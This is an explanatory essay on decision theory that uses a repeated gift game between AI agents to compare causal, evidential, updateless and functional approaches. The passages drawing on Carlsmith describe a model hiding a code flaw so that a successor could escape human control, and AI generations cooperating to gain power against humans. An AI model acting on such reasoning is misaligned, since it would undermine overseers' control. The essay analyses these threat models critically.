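*Probability in the Everett World* asks what in Everett's picture could make one caring measure better than another. *One world versus many* (2009) gives an alternative in which the weights depend on what successors remember, with 1/6 for each successor who has been through two experiments and 1/3 for each who has been through only one. It argues that this alternative is just as consistent and not obviously more absurd. An Everettian might reply that in real situations there is no natural way to count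 successors.

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) argues that branch weights, if they work at all, should apply to anything an agent values in future branches, including the welfare of people who are not her successors. A rational agent might also care about the whole set of branches. For example, she might want no branch, however small its weight, to contain a certain disaster. Deutsch and Wallace assume that everything of value lies within single branches, which excludes such an agent without showing that she is irrational.

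The idea of a caring measure also applies to episodes. Suppose today's agent gives weight 1 to its own units and weight w to those of tomorrow's agent. If the gift arrives with probability p, the earlier condition for giving, 10p > 1, becomes 10wp > 1. An agent with w = 1/5 that is sure of delivery makes the same choice as one with w = 1 that thinks delivery is 20% likely, so the choice can't reveal which of the two it is. Episodes have no amplitudes, though, so physics doesn't supply a value for w. A value between 0 and 1 would need another basis, such as the degree of continuity between the runs.

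### Where an agent's "me" could come from

An impartial goal is easy to write down, but it is less clear how an agent could come to have an indexical goal, one that refers to the agent itself, especially if someone can copy the agent. Wei Dai raised this question by comparing three designs for a selfish agent.

An agent's utility may depend on its own perceptions, as it does for a program that maximises its reward signal. Such an agent is selfish because it receives only its own signal. Suppose somebody is about to copy it, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the agent wants that copy to choose the 2 units, since both copies will be its future selves. Afterwards, the copy prefers the 1 unit for itself. The original agent would therefore like to turn itself into a different kind of agent before anyone copies it.

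The second design gives the agent a utility function over the world that includes a detailed description of the agent from the start. The agent's goal stays the same when someone copies it, but if the description fits both copies equally well, each will care about the other as much as about itself. Human selfishness can't follow this design, because people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

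An agent of the third design starts by caring about everyone and stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations. Suppose the agents in the gift game have this design and wake up without knowing the date. At first, each cares about all thirty days and would want every agent to give. Then one reads "day 12" on the wall, stops caring about the other days and takes the unit. This design is unstable in the same way as the first, because before looking at the wall the agent would have wanted to stop itself from changing.

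One response is that an agent can refer to itself with a pointer, so it doesn't need a description of itself. A pointer works like a file address, which picks out whatever is stored at that place on the machine in use, so a brain or program can refer to itself without much information. This doesn't remove the conflict between the agent before copying and the copies afterwards, because each copy's pointer then picks out that copy. Dai was unsure what to conclude. A selfish agent might fix its values as they are now, or it might decide that narrowing them was a mistake and return to the values it had before its first observation, in which case it would no longer be selfish.

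Carlsmith considers how an AI system's concern might extend to the systems that come after it. In his example, a model can hide a flaw in some code that a later model could use to escape from human control. The first model would not itself escape and can't shape the later model's goals. It might still help, in part because the two already have similar values, since developers built and trained them in similar ways. If both value a certain data structure, the first can work for the second without a deal. Carlsmith finds this possibility especially worrying. He expects a model's values to be closer to its successor's than to a given human's, though he allows that differences in training could drive them apart.

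This only works if the shared value is impartial. Two models that both want more copies of some data structure to exist, no matter where, share a goal. If each wants more reward for itself, their values are just as similar, but neither has a reason to help the other.

Carlsmith's other hypothesis is that a model might want "me" to survive or gain power, whatever "I" come to want. A model that likes paperclips would then help a later version of itself that will like staples. People do something similar when they provide for a future self whose goals will have changed somewhat, though few would provide for one who was going to become a murderer. Carlsmith suggests that a system that has to keep pursuing its objectives while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are changing might learn to cooperate with altered versions of itself. But he sees no strong reason to expect such a specific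 goal, and warns against drawing conclusions about AI systems from human psychology. An agent with this goal would favour its own descendants even if they had opposite values, but would have no such loyalty to an unrelated agent with the same values as its own.

Experiments are needed to find out which of these boundaries trained agents end up with, although *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* argues that training tends to work against seeking reward outside the episode. It is easier to work out how a boundary affects the agent's choice. The table assumes that the agent gives full weight to a unit that goes to someone inside the boundary and no weight otherwise, that the gift is certain to arrive, and that the agent considers only the effects of its choice.

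| Whose units count | Tomorrow's agent is an exact copy | Tomorrow's agent is a different program with the same values | Tomorrow's agent is a different program with different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| This run | Takes 1 | Takes 1 | Takes 1 |
| All runs of the same program | Gives 10 | Takes 1 | Takes 1 |
| All agents with the same values | Gives 10 | Gives 10 | Takes 1 |
| Everyone | Gives 10 | Gives 10 | Gives 10 |

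## Work out each option's value by its effects and by what it is evidence for

The table at the end of the last section applies to agents that consider only the effects of their choices. An agent may also treat its choice as evidence about what other agents do. In the gift game, this can lead it to give even if its goal covers only the current day.

### Four answers to the gift game

This analysis uses the sealed variant, in which today's agent chooses before it learns what yesterday's agent did, and assumes that gifts always arrive. A beyond-episode goal here counts the units on all days equally. The agent may have either kind of goal and follow either CDT or EDT, which makes four cases.

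CDT's two answers are already familiar. With an episode-bound goal the agent takes, which is better by 1 unit whatever its predecessor did. With a beyond-episode goal it gives, which is better by 9 units whatever the agents on other days do. (The gift has no effect on tomorrow's choice, since tomorrow's agent will also choose before opening its envelope.)

EDT needs two probabilities. Let p be the probability that yesterday's agent gave, given that today's agent gives, and let q be the probability that yesterday's agent gave, given that today's agent takes. With an episode-bound goal, the values are

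V(give) = 10p

V(take) = 1 + 10q

Giving is better when 10p > 1 + 10q, or

p − q > 0.1

So the agent gives if the probability of a gift from yesterday is more than 0.1 higher when it gives than when it takes. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.6 probability that yesterday's agent made the same choice as it does. Then p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, so giving is worth 6 units and taking 5. If the probability of the same choice is 0.55, the two options are equal in value, which agrees with Lewis's formula (1 + r)/2 when r is one tenth. If it is 0.5, giving is worth 5 units and taking 6, the values Carlsmith gives.

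The choice depends only on the difference between p and q. An agent with p = 0.25 and q = 0.1 gives, even though it thinks the envelope is probably empty, because giving is worth 2.5 and taking is worth 2. If p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, giving is worth 9.5 and taking is worth 10, so the agent takes even though it is nearly sure of a gift.

The last case is EDT with a beyond-episode goal. Every gift adds 9 units to the total, whoever makes it. If an agent's giving is evidence that n more of the other agents give, on average, then giving is better than taking by 9 × (1 + n) units. With thirty perfectly correlated agents, n is 29 and the difference is 270 units. The agent takes only if n is below −1, which means its giving is evidence that, on average, more than one fewer of the others give. Copies that face the same choice are unlikely to be that strongly anti-correlated.

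| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Episode-bound goal | Takes, and gains 1 | Gives if p − q > 0.1 |
| Beyond-episode goal | Gives, and gains 9 | Gives unless n < −1 |

The values of p and q depend on what the agents know about each other, and they could be equal if the agents know the date. The agent on day 1 has no predecessor, so with an episode-bound goal it takes. If the agent on day 2 knows the date and how day 1's agent reasons, it is sure that its envelope is empty whichever option it chooses, so it takes too. The agent on day 3 can work this out and does the same, and so on through the month. Agents that follow EDT and have episode-bound goals will therefore give only if something interrupts this chain of reasoning, such as doubt about the date or about how the others reason.

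In the open variant, the agent already knows what its predecessor did. After a gift, p and q are both 1, and after no gift they are both 0. Their difference is always zero, so an agent with an episode-bound goal takes under both EDT and CDT. An agent that adopts a rule before it learns anything might still give, as the next section explains. Agents with beyond-episode goals continue to give under both theories, unless a gift would make later agents less generous by enough to cancel the gain of 9.

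### A thousand copies and a threshold

Under both theories, an agent with a beyond-episode goal should usually give, because each gift does some good by itself. Their answers can differ when a single contribution achieves nothing. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent run in separate rooms, and each may spend 1 unit. If at least 900 do so, the group gains 5,000 units. Every copy wants to maximize the group's total, and none learns what the others chose.

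Under CDT, a copy's unit makes a difference only if exactly 899 of the other 999 copies spend theirs. If the probability of that is d, spending is worth 5,000d − 1 units, so the copy spends only if d is greater than 1 in 5,000. Under EDT with near-perfect correlation, spending is evidence that practically all the copies spend, for a net gain of 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 units, while not spending is evidence that practically none do, for a net gain of zero.

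How far apart the theories are depends on what the copy believes about the others:

| Belief about the other 999 copies | Chance that exactly 899 spend | Value of spending under CDT | Value of spending under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each spends independently, with a known chance of 50% | Practically 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Each spends independently, with a known chance of 90% | About 4.2% | About 209 | About 209 |
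| Every number of spenders from 0 to 999 is equally likely | 0.1% | 4 | About 574 |
| Practically all will choose as this copy does | Practically 0 | About −1 | About 4,000 |

In the first two rows, the copy already knows how common spending is, so its own choice gives it no further evidence and the theories agree. In the third row, it has no idea how common spending is, and EDT treats the copy's choice as one more sample. Spending then raises the probability of reaching 900 from about 1% to about 19%, which is worth about 908 units. Spending is also evidence that 333 more copies are each spending a unit. Subtracting those units and the copy's own leaves 574.

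The correlation is strongest in the last row, and that is why a follower of CDT refuses there. If the copies nearly always act alike, a count of exactly 899 is very unlikely. A thousand followers of CDT with identical goals may therefore all keep their units and miss a gain that every one of them wants. In their defence, none of them could have obtained it by choosing differently.

Large elections have a similar structure. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a voter who values her candidate's victory at 100, the opponent's at −100 and the trouble of voting at −1. She thinks there is about 1 chance in 10,000 that the result will come down to one vote. By CDT, the expected benefit of voting is about 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02, much too small to outweigh the trouble. But she expects 1 or 2% of her candidate's supporters to decide as she does, for the same reasons. EDT recommends voting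 if her decision to vote is evidence that raises her candidate's chance of winning by more than half a percentage point, which is plausible in a close race.

CDT doesn't always advise against contributing to a large group effort. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) cites a 2007 argument by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan about altruistic voters. As the electorate grows, the chance of casting the deciding vote falls, but the total benefit to everybody rises in the same proportion, so the expected benefit needn't shrink. In the third row of the table, a million copies with a prize of 5 million units would give the same value of 4 under CDT.

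Neal himself rejects the evidential reason for voting and offers a counterexample. A selfish but conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate and knows that most conscientious people are conservative. She thinks her decision whether to vote is a sign of what other conscientious people will do, but not of what anyone else will do. If she votes, she should expect a higher turnout for the other side, so under EDT she should stay at home. Neal finds this reasoning bizarre. He suspects that EDT appeals to people in the usual voting example because its recommendation there matches their moral feelings.

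### Better whatever the others did

The usual argument for CDT in such cases is dominance, the principle that an agent should choose one option over another if it is better in every possible state of the world. In the sealed gift game, taking is better in every state for an agent with an episode-bound goal.

Dominance applies only when the states are independent of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he shouldn't study. He ignores that studying makes passing more likely. CDT and EDT disagree about which kind of independence dominance requires. The contents of the envelope are causally independent of today's choice, but they are not evidentially independent of it if the agents are correlated. In that case, a follower of EDT can say that taking the unit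 repeats the student's mistake.

Defenders of CDT have a further argument, which builds on the friend who can see inside the opaque box. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that an agent usually calculates expected utility because it doesn't know which option is best in light of all the facts. In Newcomb's problem it does know. It also knows in the envelope case, so an agent that follows EDT gives even though it knows that taking would leave it 1 unit better off.

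Neal connects this to the "sure-thing" principle, which says that if you would prefer an option whichever state you knew to be the case, you should also prefer it when you don't know the state. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky found that some people break this rule when they are uncertain, and called the reasoning behind it quasi-magical thinking. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that learning what is in the box changes a person's problem, because her act is then no longer evidence of what the box contains. He thinks that assuming this change doesn't matter begs the question against EDT.

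Keeping one's units is the dominant option only in some cases. If the agent's goal covers all days, giving dominates, because it is better by 9 whatever the others do. In the case of the thousand copies, neither option dominates, because spending is better if exactly 899 others spend and worse otherwise.

### Who ends up richer

Followers of EDT have a well-known reply to the dominance argument: "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" In the sealed gift game, perfectly correlated givers with a predecessor end each day with 10 units, while takers end it with 1.

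It matters which agents one compares. Suppose that program A gives on 90% of days and program B on 10%, with each day's choice independent of the others. Somebody runs both programs for equally long, and we ignore the first day of each run. These are the average holdings at the end of the day:

| | Agents that gave | Agents that took |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 9 | 10 |
| Program B | 1 | 2 |
| Both together | 8.2 | 2.8 |

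Takers are richer by 1 unit within each program, but givers are richer by 5.4 units across both programs, because nine out of ten givers run program A and nine out of ten takers run program B. An agent that doesn't know which program it runs has p = 0.82 and q = 0.18, so under EDT it should give. If it learns which program it runs, p and q become equal, and under EDT it should take.

A follower of CDT would say that the givers owe their wealth to the program they run and that giving only costs them a unit. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares people who take one box in Newcomb's problem to people who fly business class. Business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket wouldn't make anyone rich. Similarly, those who took one box and got a million had better options to begin with.

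Neal designed an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single prediction for a whole population based on what most of its members choose. Suppose a participant knows that either 80% or 20% of people take one box, but doesn't know which. If she considers herself typical and takes one box, she should be 80% confident that most people do the same and that the opaque box holds $1 million. EDT therefore seems to recommend taking one box. But if anyone's opaque box holds the million, everyone's does, so in any given population the people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. Neal thinks the prisoner's dilemma is closer to this problem than to the original, since the other prisoner's choice is no more a prediction about you than about anybody else of your type.

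That argument works best for agents that belong to a common population, as the gift game's agents might. A follower of EDT could still object that Neal's comparison holds the population fixed, even though the participant doesn't know which population she is in and her choice is her best evidence about it.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers on both sides often argue about who ends up richer without defining what it means for a decision theory to do well. He proposes to imagine that someone imposes a theory on an entire population, perhaps through education, and to measure how well its members then do. By this standard, a theory that made everybody give in the gift game would do well, with 10 units a day instead of 1. But a follower of CDT can accept those figures and deny that they bear on the choice of one agent, which can't impose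 anything on its predecessor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a causal theorist may even say that it is rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but still irrational to take one box afterwards.

### The smoking lesion

EDT has more trouble with an example from medicine. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get cancer. Susan knows this and enjoys smoking. In the figures of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, smoking adds 1 to the value of her life and cancer subtracts 10. She puts the probability of cancer at 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. Then

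V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(abstain) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2

EDT appears to imply that she should abstain, although abstaining would not protect her. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1 whether or not she has the lesion. Ahmed himself agrees that she should smoke, and Neal knows of nobody who disagrees.

Statisticians would call the lesion a confounder, as Sjölander notes. EDT, on this simple reading, uses the average outcome among people who smoke, while CDT uses the average outcome there would be if everyone were made to smoke. The two averages differ because people who smoke have the lesion more often.

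If copies of an agent choose alike because they share a design, their design plays the same role in the gift game as the lesion does in Susan's case. The design causes both yesterday's gift and today's, and today's gift doesn't cause yesterday's. So someone who thinks Susan should smoke has some reason to think that an agent with an episode-bound goal should take.

### The tickle defence

Many followers of EDT answer that Susan should smoke on their theory too, if it is properly applied. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving. Susan can notice the craving before she decides, and can already infer from it that she probably has the lesion. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the lesion. If she puts the probability of cancer at 0.8 either way, smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −8, so she smokes. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, and say the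 craving "screens off" the evidence that her choice would otherwise provide.

The philosopher Ellery Eells extended the defence to Newcomb's problem. On his view, whatever makes the prediction accurate can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows those, her choice is no longer evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus (2023)*, Eells thinks that even without a tickle there is a "metatickle", which comes from the agent's ability to anticipate her own choice.

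Suppose today's agent in the sealed gift game notices, partway through its reasoning, that it is inclined to give. Its predecessor was probably inclined to give too, so today's agent already expects a gift. If its final choice then changes the probability of a gift by only 0.05, p − q is below 0.1, so the agent takes. A follower of EDT could therefore start out inclined to give and end up agreeing with CDT.

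Critics have found several gaps in the defence. Some agents don't know their desires, or don't act on them. The philosopher Paul Horwich objected that an agent may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. Eells responded with a version in which the agent keeps updating her beliefs as she deliberates. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, also models deliberation as a process over time, and argues that when deliberation is properly understood, introspection can break the correlation between choice and prediction. His claim is modest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

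Copies may be another exception. In a passage that Neal quotes, Ahmed imagines two prisoners who deliberate by the same chancy mechanism. Even if a prisoner knows her beliefs, desires and inclination halfway through, she can learn what she will decide only by deciding. Until then, either decision is still evidence about her partner's. If this is right, the tickle defence stops EDT from giving bad advice about smoking without undermining EDT's case for cooperating with a copy.

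Neal uses the same idea against EDT. In his version of the smoking case, everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer. The lesion makes people more likely to follow a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Susan can't learn from a craving whether she has the lesion before she decides, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks she should still smoke, because she can't avoid cancer by reasoning in a way she considers irrational.

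Ahmed dismissed such a lesion as absurd, because a realistic one would also cause smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and for them the choice of decision rule would make no difference. Neal answers that one can imagine a population in which everyone has heard of it. Eells argued that a common cause can't affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that careful people have disagreed about the right rule for decades, which means many of them must be making a mistake.

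A follower of EDT who wants to cooperate with a copy can either accept that Susan should abstain in Neal's version or look for a difference between the cases. Yudkowsky and Soares offer one, which is that yesterday's agent carried out the same procedure that today's agent is carrying out, while a tumour doesn't carry out any procedure. But this defends the idea of a shared rule, which the correlation alone doesn't provide.

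### Good news and good outcomes

Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT amounts to managing the news. On his view, its followers choose the act they would be happiest to hear they had chosen, when they should be trying to bring about good outcomes. Defenders can turn this into a point in favour of EDT. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adopts a theory of utility in which an act's desirability equals its value under EDT. On that theory, followers of CDT have to say that rational agents sometimes choose an act they find less desirable than another available one. EDT also doesn't need the concept of causation, which philosophers find hard to define.

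The complaint is easier to assess when someone offers the agent information. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a case in which the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays £100,000. EDT recommends paying. Neal describes the reverse situation, in which EDT recommends paying for a test for the lesion and then smoking whatever the result. He considers this clearly irrational.

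Both can happen in the sealed gift game. Suppose an agent with an episode-bound goal thinks its predecessor matches its choice with probability 0.9. It is about to give and expects 9 units. Someone then offers to open the envelope before it chooses. The agent knows it would then take regardless of what was inside, and would get 1 + 10g units on average, where g is the probability of a gift if it accepts the offer.

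If accepting the offer is as bad a sign as taking, then g is 0.1 and the agent expects 2 units, so it would pay up to 7 units to keep the envelope closed. If accepting isn't evidence of anything, because the predecessor had no such offer, then g stays at 0.9 and the agent expects 10 units, so it would pay up to 1 unit to have the envelope opened. An agent that follows CDT takes in both cases and would pay nothing to have the envelope opened or kept closed.

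Ahmed's reply about different problems applies here too. Once the agent has the information, its choice can no longer give it good news, and Ahmed considers that a real change in its situation. Critics think this describes the fault without excusing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a 2024 proof by Nielsen that CDT is the only theory that respects the value of information, and a 2022 result by Bacon that only an agent that follows CDT maximises the expectation of actual value. Bacon thinks this quantity should guide action, but a follower of EDT is unlikely to agree.

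### How alike the agents have to be

An agent that follows EDT still has to estimate p and q. Two runs of a deterministic program with the same input must make the same choice, so p is 1 and q is 0. Most pairs of agents are less alike. They may have different instructions or memories, come from different developers, or choose partly at random.

The rate at which two agents agree can be a badly misleading estimate of p − q. Suppose two agents each give on 90% of days, independently. They make the same choice 82% of the time, but to someone who knows their habits, neither agent's choice is evidence about the other's, so p − q is zero. The same holds for exact copies of a program that chooses at random with known odds.

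A simple model separates shared reasoning from coincidence. Suppose that with probability c the other agent goes through the same reasoning and reaches the same result, and otherwise it gives with probability g whatever this agent does. Then

p = c + (1 − c) × g

q = (1 − c) × g

and p − q = c. In the gift game, a follower of EDT with an episode-bound goal should give if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its predecessor's choice came from the same reasoning. It doesn't need to know g.

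Neal models agents that merely belong to the same population. An agent doesn't know what fraction of the population cooperates, and its own choice shifts its estimate. If its prior knowledge is roughly what it would have after seeing 2a similar agents, half of whom cooperated, then

p − q = 1 / (2a + 1)

The more an agent knows about how similar agents behave, the less informative its own choice is. In Neal's prisoner's dilemma, where a million dollars is at stake against a thousand, EDT recommends cooperating if the agent has seen fewer than about 1,000 cases. The stakes in the gift game are only ten to one, so EDT stops recommending giving after far fewer cases. The agent gives after seeing four gifts and four refusals, when p − q is 1/9, but takes after seeing five of each, when p − q is 1/11.

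For the same reason, data pooled from many agents can overstate the correlation that matters to one of them. The two programs in the earlier table have a pooled p − q of 0.64, but p − q is zero for an agent that knows which program it runs. An estimate has to use everything the agent already knows about itself, including any inclination it has noticed.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models an estimate of this kind, telling them how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but never at the highest similarity scores.

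Kundu and colleagues also propose a formal model. It assumes that when everyone plays the same strategy and one player considers switching, each other player would make the same switch with probability b. For their prisoner's dilemma, any b above one half makes full cooperation the only stable outcome. In the gift game, if everybody gives, an agent that considers taking expects 11 − 10b units instead of 10, so it has no reason to switch if b is at least the familiar threshold of 0.1. Kundu and colleagues present this as a description of how the models behave, and say that treating it as advice would require accepting some EDT-style reasoning.

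To calculate realistic similarity scores, the study had five models answer questions from existing tests of moral judgement, personality, expert knowledge and views on Newcomb-like problems. It measured similarity by how often the answers agreed and by having one model rate another's answers and explanations. Most scores were between 62% and 99%. Agreement was low on the test of expert knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam, but the models still rated one another as similar.

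These scores don't estimate p − q, since two models can agree on personality questions without being likely to make the same choice in a dilemma. Yet the models generally cooperated about as much whichever test the score came from, and some did so even when it came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues say a score justifies cooperation only to the extent that it is evidence about what the other player will do.

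*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (2025)* instead describes an agent that gets no score from outside. The agent treats its own deliberation as evidence about other agents that seem to deliberate similarly, so it learns to predict them partly by observing itself. It can still mistake a superficial similarity for a shared way of choosing.

The precision an estimate needs depends on the stakes. In the sealed gift game, a follower of EDT makes the same choice whether it estimates p − q at 0.3 or 0.9. If the gift were 2 units instead of 10, the condition would be 2p > 1 + 2q, or p − q > 0.5, and the two estimates would lead to different choices.

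## Consider choosing a policy instead of a single act

In the open variant of the gift game, where today's agent already knows whether yesterday's agent gave, an agent with an episode-bound goal should take, according to both CDT and EDT. But if all the agents take, each ends its day with 1 unit, when every agent after the first could have had 10.

A policy is a rule that says what to do in every situation the agent might meet. In the gift game there are two situations, a gift and no gift, so there are four policies. These are the results if thirty copies all follow the same policy and the first copy receives nothing:

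| Policy | Holdings on day 1 | Holdings on later days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give | 0 | 10 each day | 290 |
| Give only after no gift | 0 | 11 and 0 by turns | 165 |
| Give only after a gift | 1 | 1 each day | 30 |
| Always take | 1 | 1 each day | 30 |

Nobody makes the first gift under a policy of giving only after receiving one, though the policy may look like a fair compromise. If the first copy received a gift from outside, everyone would earn 10 a day until a single mistaken refusal ended the giving for good.

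An agent with an episode-bound goal doesn't care about the total, but on any day after the first, it has 10 units if all the copies always give and only 1 if they always take. Before it learns whether it has a gift, it can therefore prefer that they all give. Once it learns, it does better by taking, but under the two theories in this section, it should still give.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

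Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. As Demski and Garrabrant describe it, a UDT agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to doing.

An agent that chooses a policy can still use what it learns. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He should obviously choose hummus, although avocado looked better on his original beliefs. Abram Demski replied that UDT also recommends hummus, because even on those beliefs, choosing whichever sandwich he turns out to like is a better policy than always choosing avocado. But a UDT agent judges how to respond to information by the probabilities it had before receiving it.

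Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that twins should cooperate because they share a rule is based on functional decision theory (FDT), which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented in a philosophy journal. An FDT agent takes into account everything that depends on the output of its decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will almost certainly show the same, though neither affects the other. FDT counts this link but ignores a coincidence such as both calculators being pink, because changing the colour of one would not change the colour of the other.

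FDT also treats observations differently from CDT and EDT. When today's agent finds a gift, it still considers the possibility of an empty day. It asks what would follow if its procedure answered "take" on learning that there was a gift. Yesterday's agent, which was probably in the same position, would have taken too, and today's agent would probably have received nothing, so today's agent gives.

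Considering one situation at a time can still mislead the agent. If it assumes that its procedure takes after no gift, the total in the table is 30 whatever the procedure does after a gift, so the agent has no reason to give. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent compares whole policies, though this makes no difference to the examples in their paper.

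UDT and FDT agree in most examples. Demski describes FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories, and UDT as the more concrete proposal. Under UDT, an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to its own prior probabilities. FDT focuses on how an agent should reason about what depends on the output of its own decision procedure.

That problem remains even if the agent chooses its policy early. Suppose a follower of CDT with an episode-bound goal chooses a policy before it learns whether it has a gift. It still chooses to take, because its policy can't affect yesterday's agent. It would choose giving only if its decision set the policy for all the copies, as a designer's decision might. To choose giving in the open variant, the agent needs both to choose its policy early and to have a reason to treat the other copies' choices as linked to its own.

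FDT and EDT recommend different actions in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and reliable predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is free of termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse.

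When the letter arrives, an owner who follows EDT pays, because paying would prove that she has no termites. This is true even if she knows her own mind perfectly, so the tickle defence doesn't help. But owners who would pay get termites just as often as owners who would refuse. If the probability of termites is 10%, owners who would pay also lose $1,000 in the 90% of cases without termites, an average of $900. An owner who follows CDT or FDT refuses. A follower of EDT who chose a policy before any letter came would also refuse, because her policy would be no evidence about termites.

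### A benefit that has already arrived

An agent that has received today's gift is in much the same position as the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker. In Yudkowsky and Soares's description, the traveller is dying in a desert, and a driver offers a lift into the city if the traveller promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

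In the city, the traveller is safe and paying costs her $1,000. CDT recommends keeping the money, and so does EDT, since she already knows that she survived. A traveller who can foresee this can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her behind.

If the driver predicts both kinds of traveller with 99% accuracy, a traveller who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. One who wouldn't pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Under UDT and FDT, the traveller should pay. She pays because the driver's decision depended on what her decision procedure would do in the city, not to cause her rescue after the event.

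Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the thousand after seeing that both boxes are full. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the difference comes from the wording, or from the moral overtones of the hitchhiker case, where refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life.

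Carlsmith discusses a similar exchange between successive AI systems with different goals. An earlier system might help a later one gain power, expecting it to use some of that power for the earlier system's goals. The two couldn't bargain, because the later one might not exist yet, and by the time it could return the favour it would no longer need the earlier one's help. Yudkowsky has suggested that such systems could cooperate through their decision theory. The earlier one would help only if it predicted that the later one would reciprocate, and the later one would reciprocate because that prediction depended on whether it would do so.

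Carlsmith thinks this deserves serious attention, but he doubts that it would be easy. The earlier system would have to predict its successor well. A system might check another's promise by inspecting its code, but the other would have to build the commitment into itself, and the first would have to understand it. Carlsmith considers these strong assumptions for neural networks only somewhat more capable than people, in a world that people still control. He thinks Yudkowsky assumes too quickly that AI systems would unite against humans, and that anyone whose worries depend on such cooperation should say so. Cooperation is easier in the gift game because its agents are copies, so they have better grounds for expecting one another to follow the same rule.

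### A benefit that never arrives

An agent that finds no gift knows that the benefit of a giving policy hasn't reached it. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes an extreme version of this situation. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's decisions, says it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You knew nothing of this before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

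Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying just costs $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, while UDT recommends paying. If Omega came back every week, paying could be an ordinary investment, since it might make a reward more likely next time.

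The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability a under either policy, paying is the better policy when a is above 0.505. This is Lewis's threshold (1 + r)/2 again, with r equal to 100/10,000.

Counterfactual mugging is the purest case of acting for an outcome that an agent knows it will never see. In the gift game, tomorrow's agent receives the units that today's agent never observes, but in counterfactual mugging nobody receives the $10,000. Extending the agent's goal to other episodes, or to everyone in the world, therefore gives it no reason to pay. Paying also doesn't cause anything good or give the agent good news. Nesov rules out an appeal to the Everett interpretation by supposing that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches. The only remaining reason to pay is that paying is part of the best policy.

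An obvious objection is that the agent should care about the world it is in. The chance of heads was one half, but now it is zero, and the agent never promised to pay. Supporters of paying reply that if the coin had landed heads, Omega would have told an agent disposed to refuse that it had been ready to hand over $10,000 but had predicted a refusal after tails. The agent would then wish it were disposed to pay. A critic can accept this and still deny that the disposition makes it rational to pay after tails.

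Another argument uses a symmetrical version, in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid after the opposite result. People who pay in both cases gain $9,900 for certain, and people who refuse in both gain nothing. This seems to show that agents earn more if they care about results that didn't occur. But a follower of EDT might pay here without caring about them, because paying after tails is evidence that they would also have paid after heads, and therefore that they will receive the $10,000. They don't have this reason to pay in Nesov's version, where no money follows the payment.

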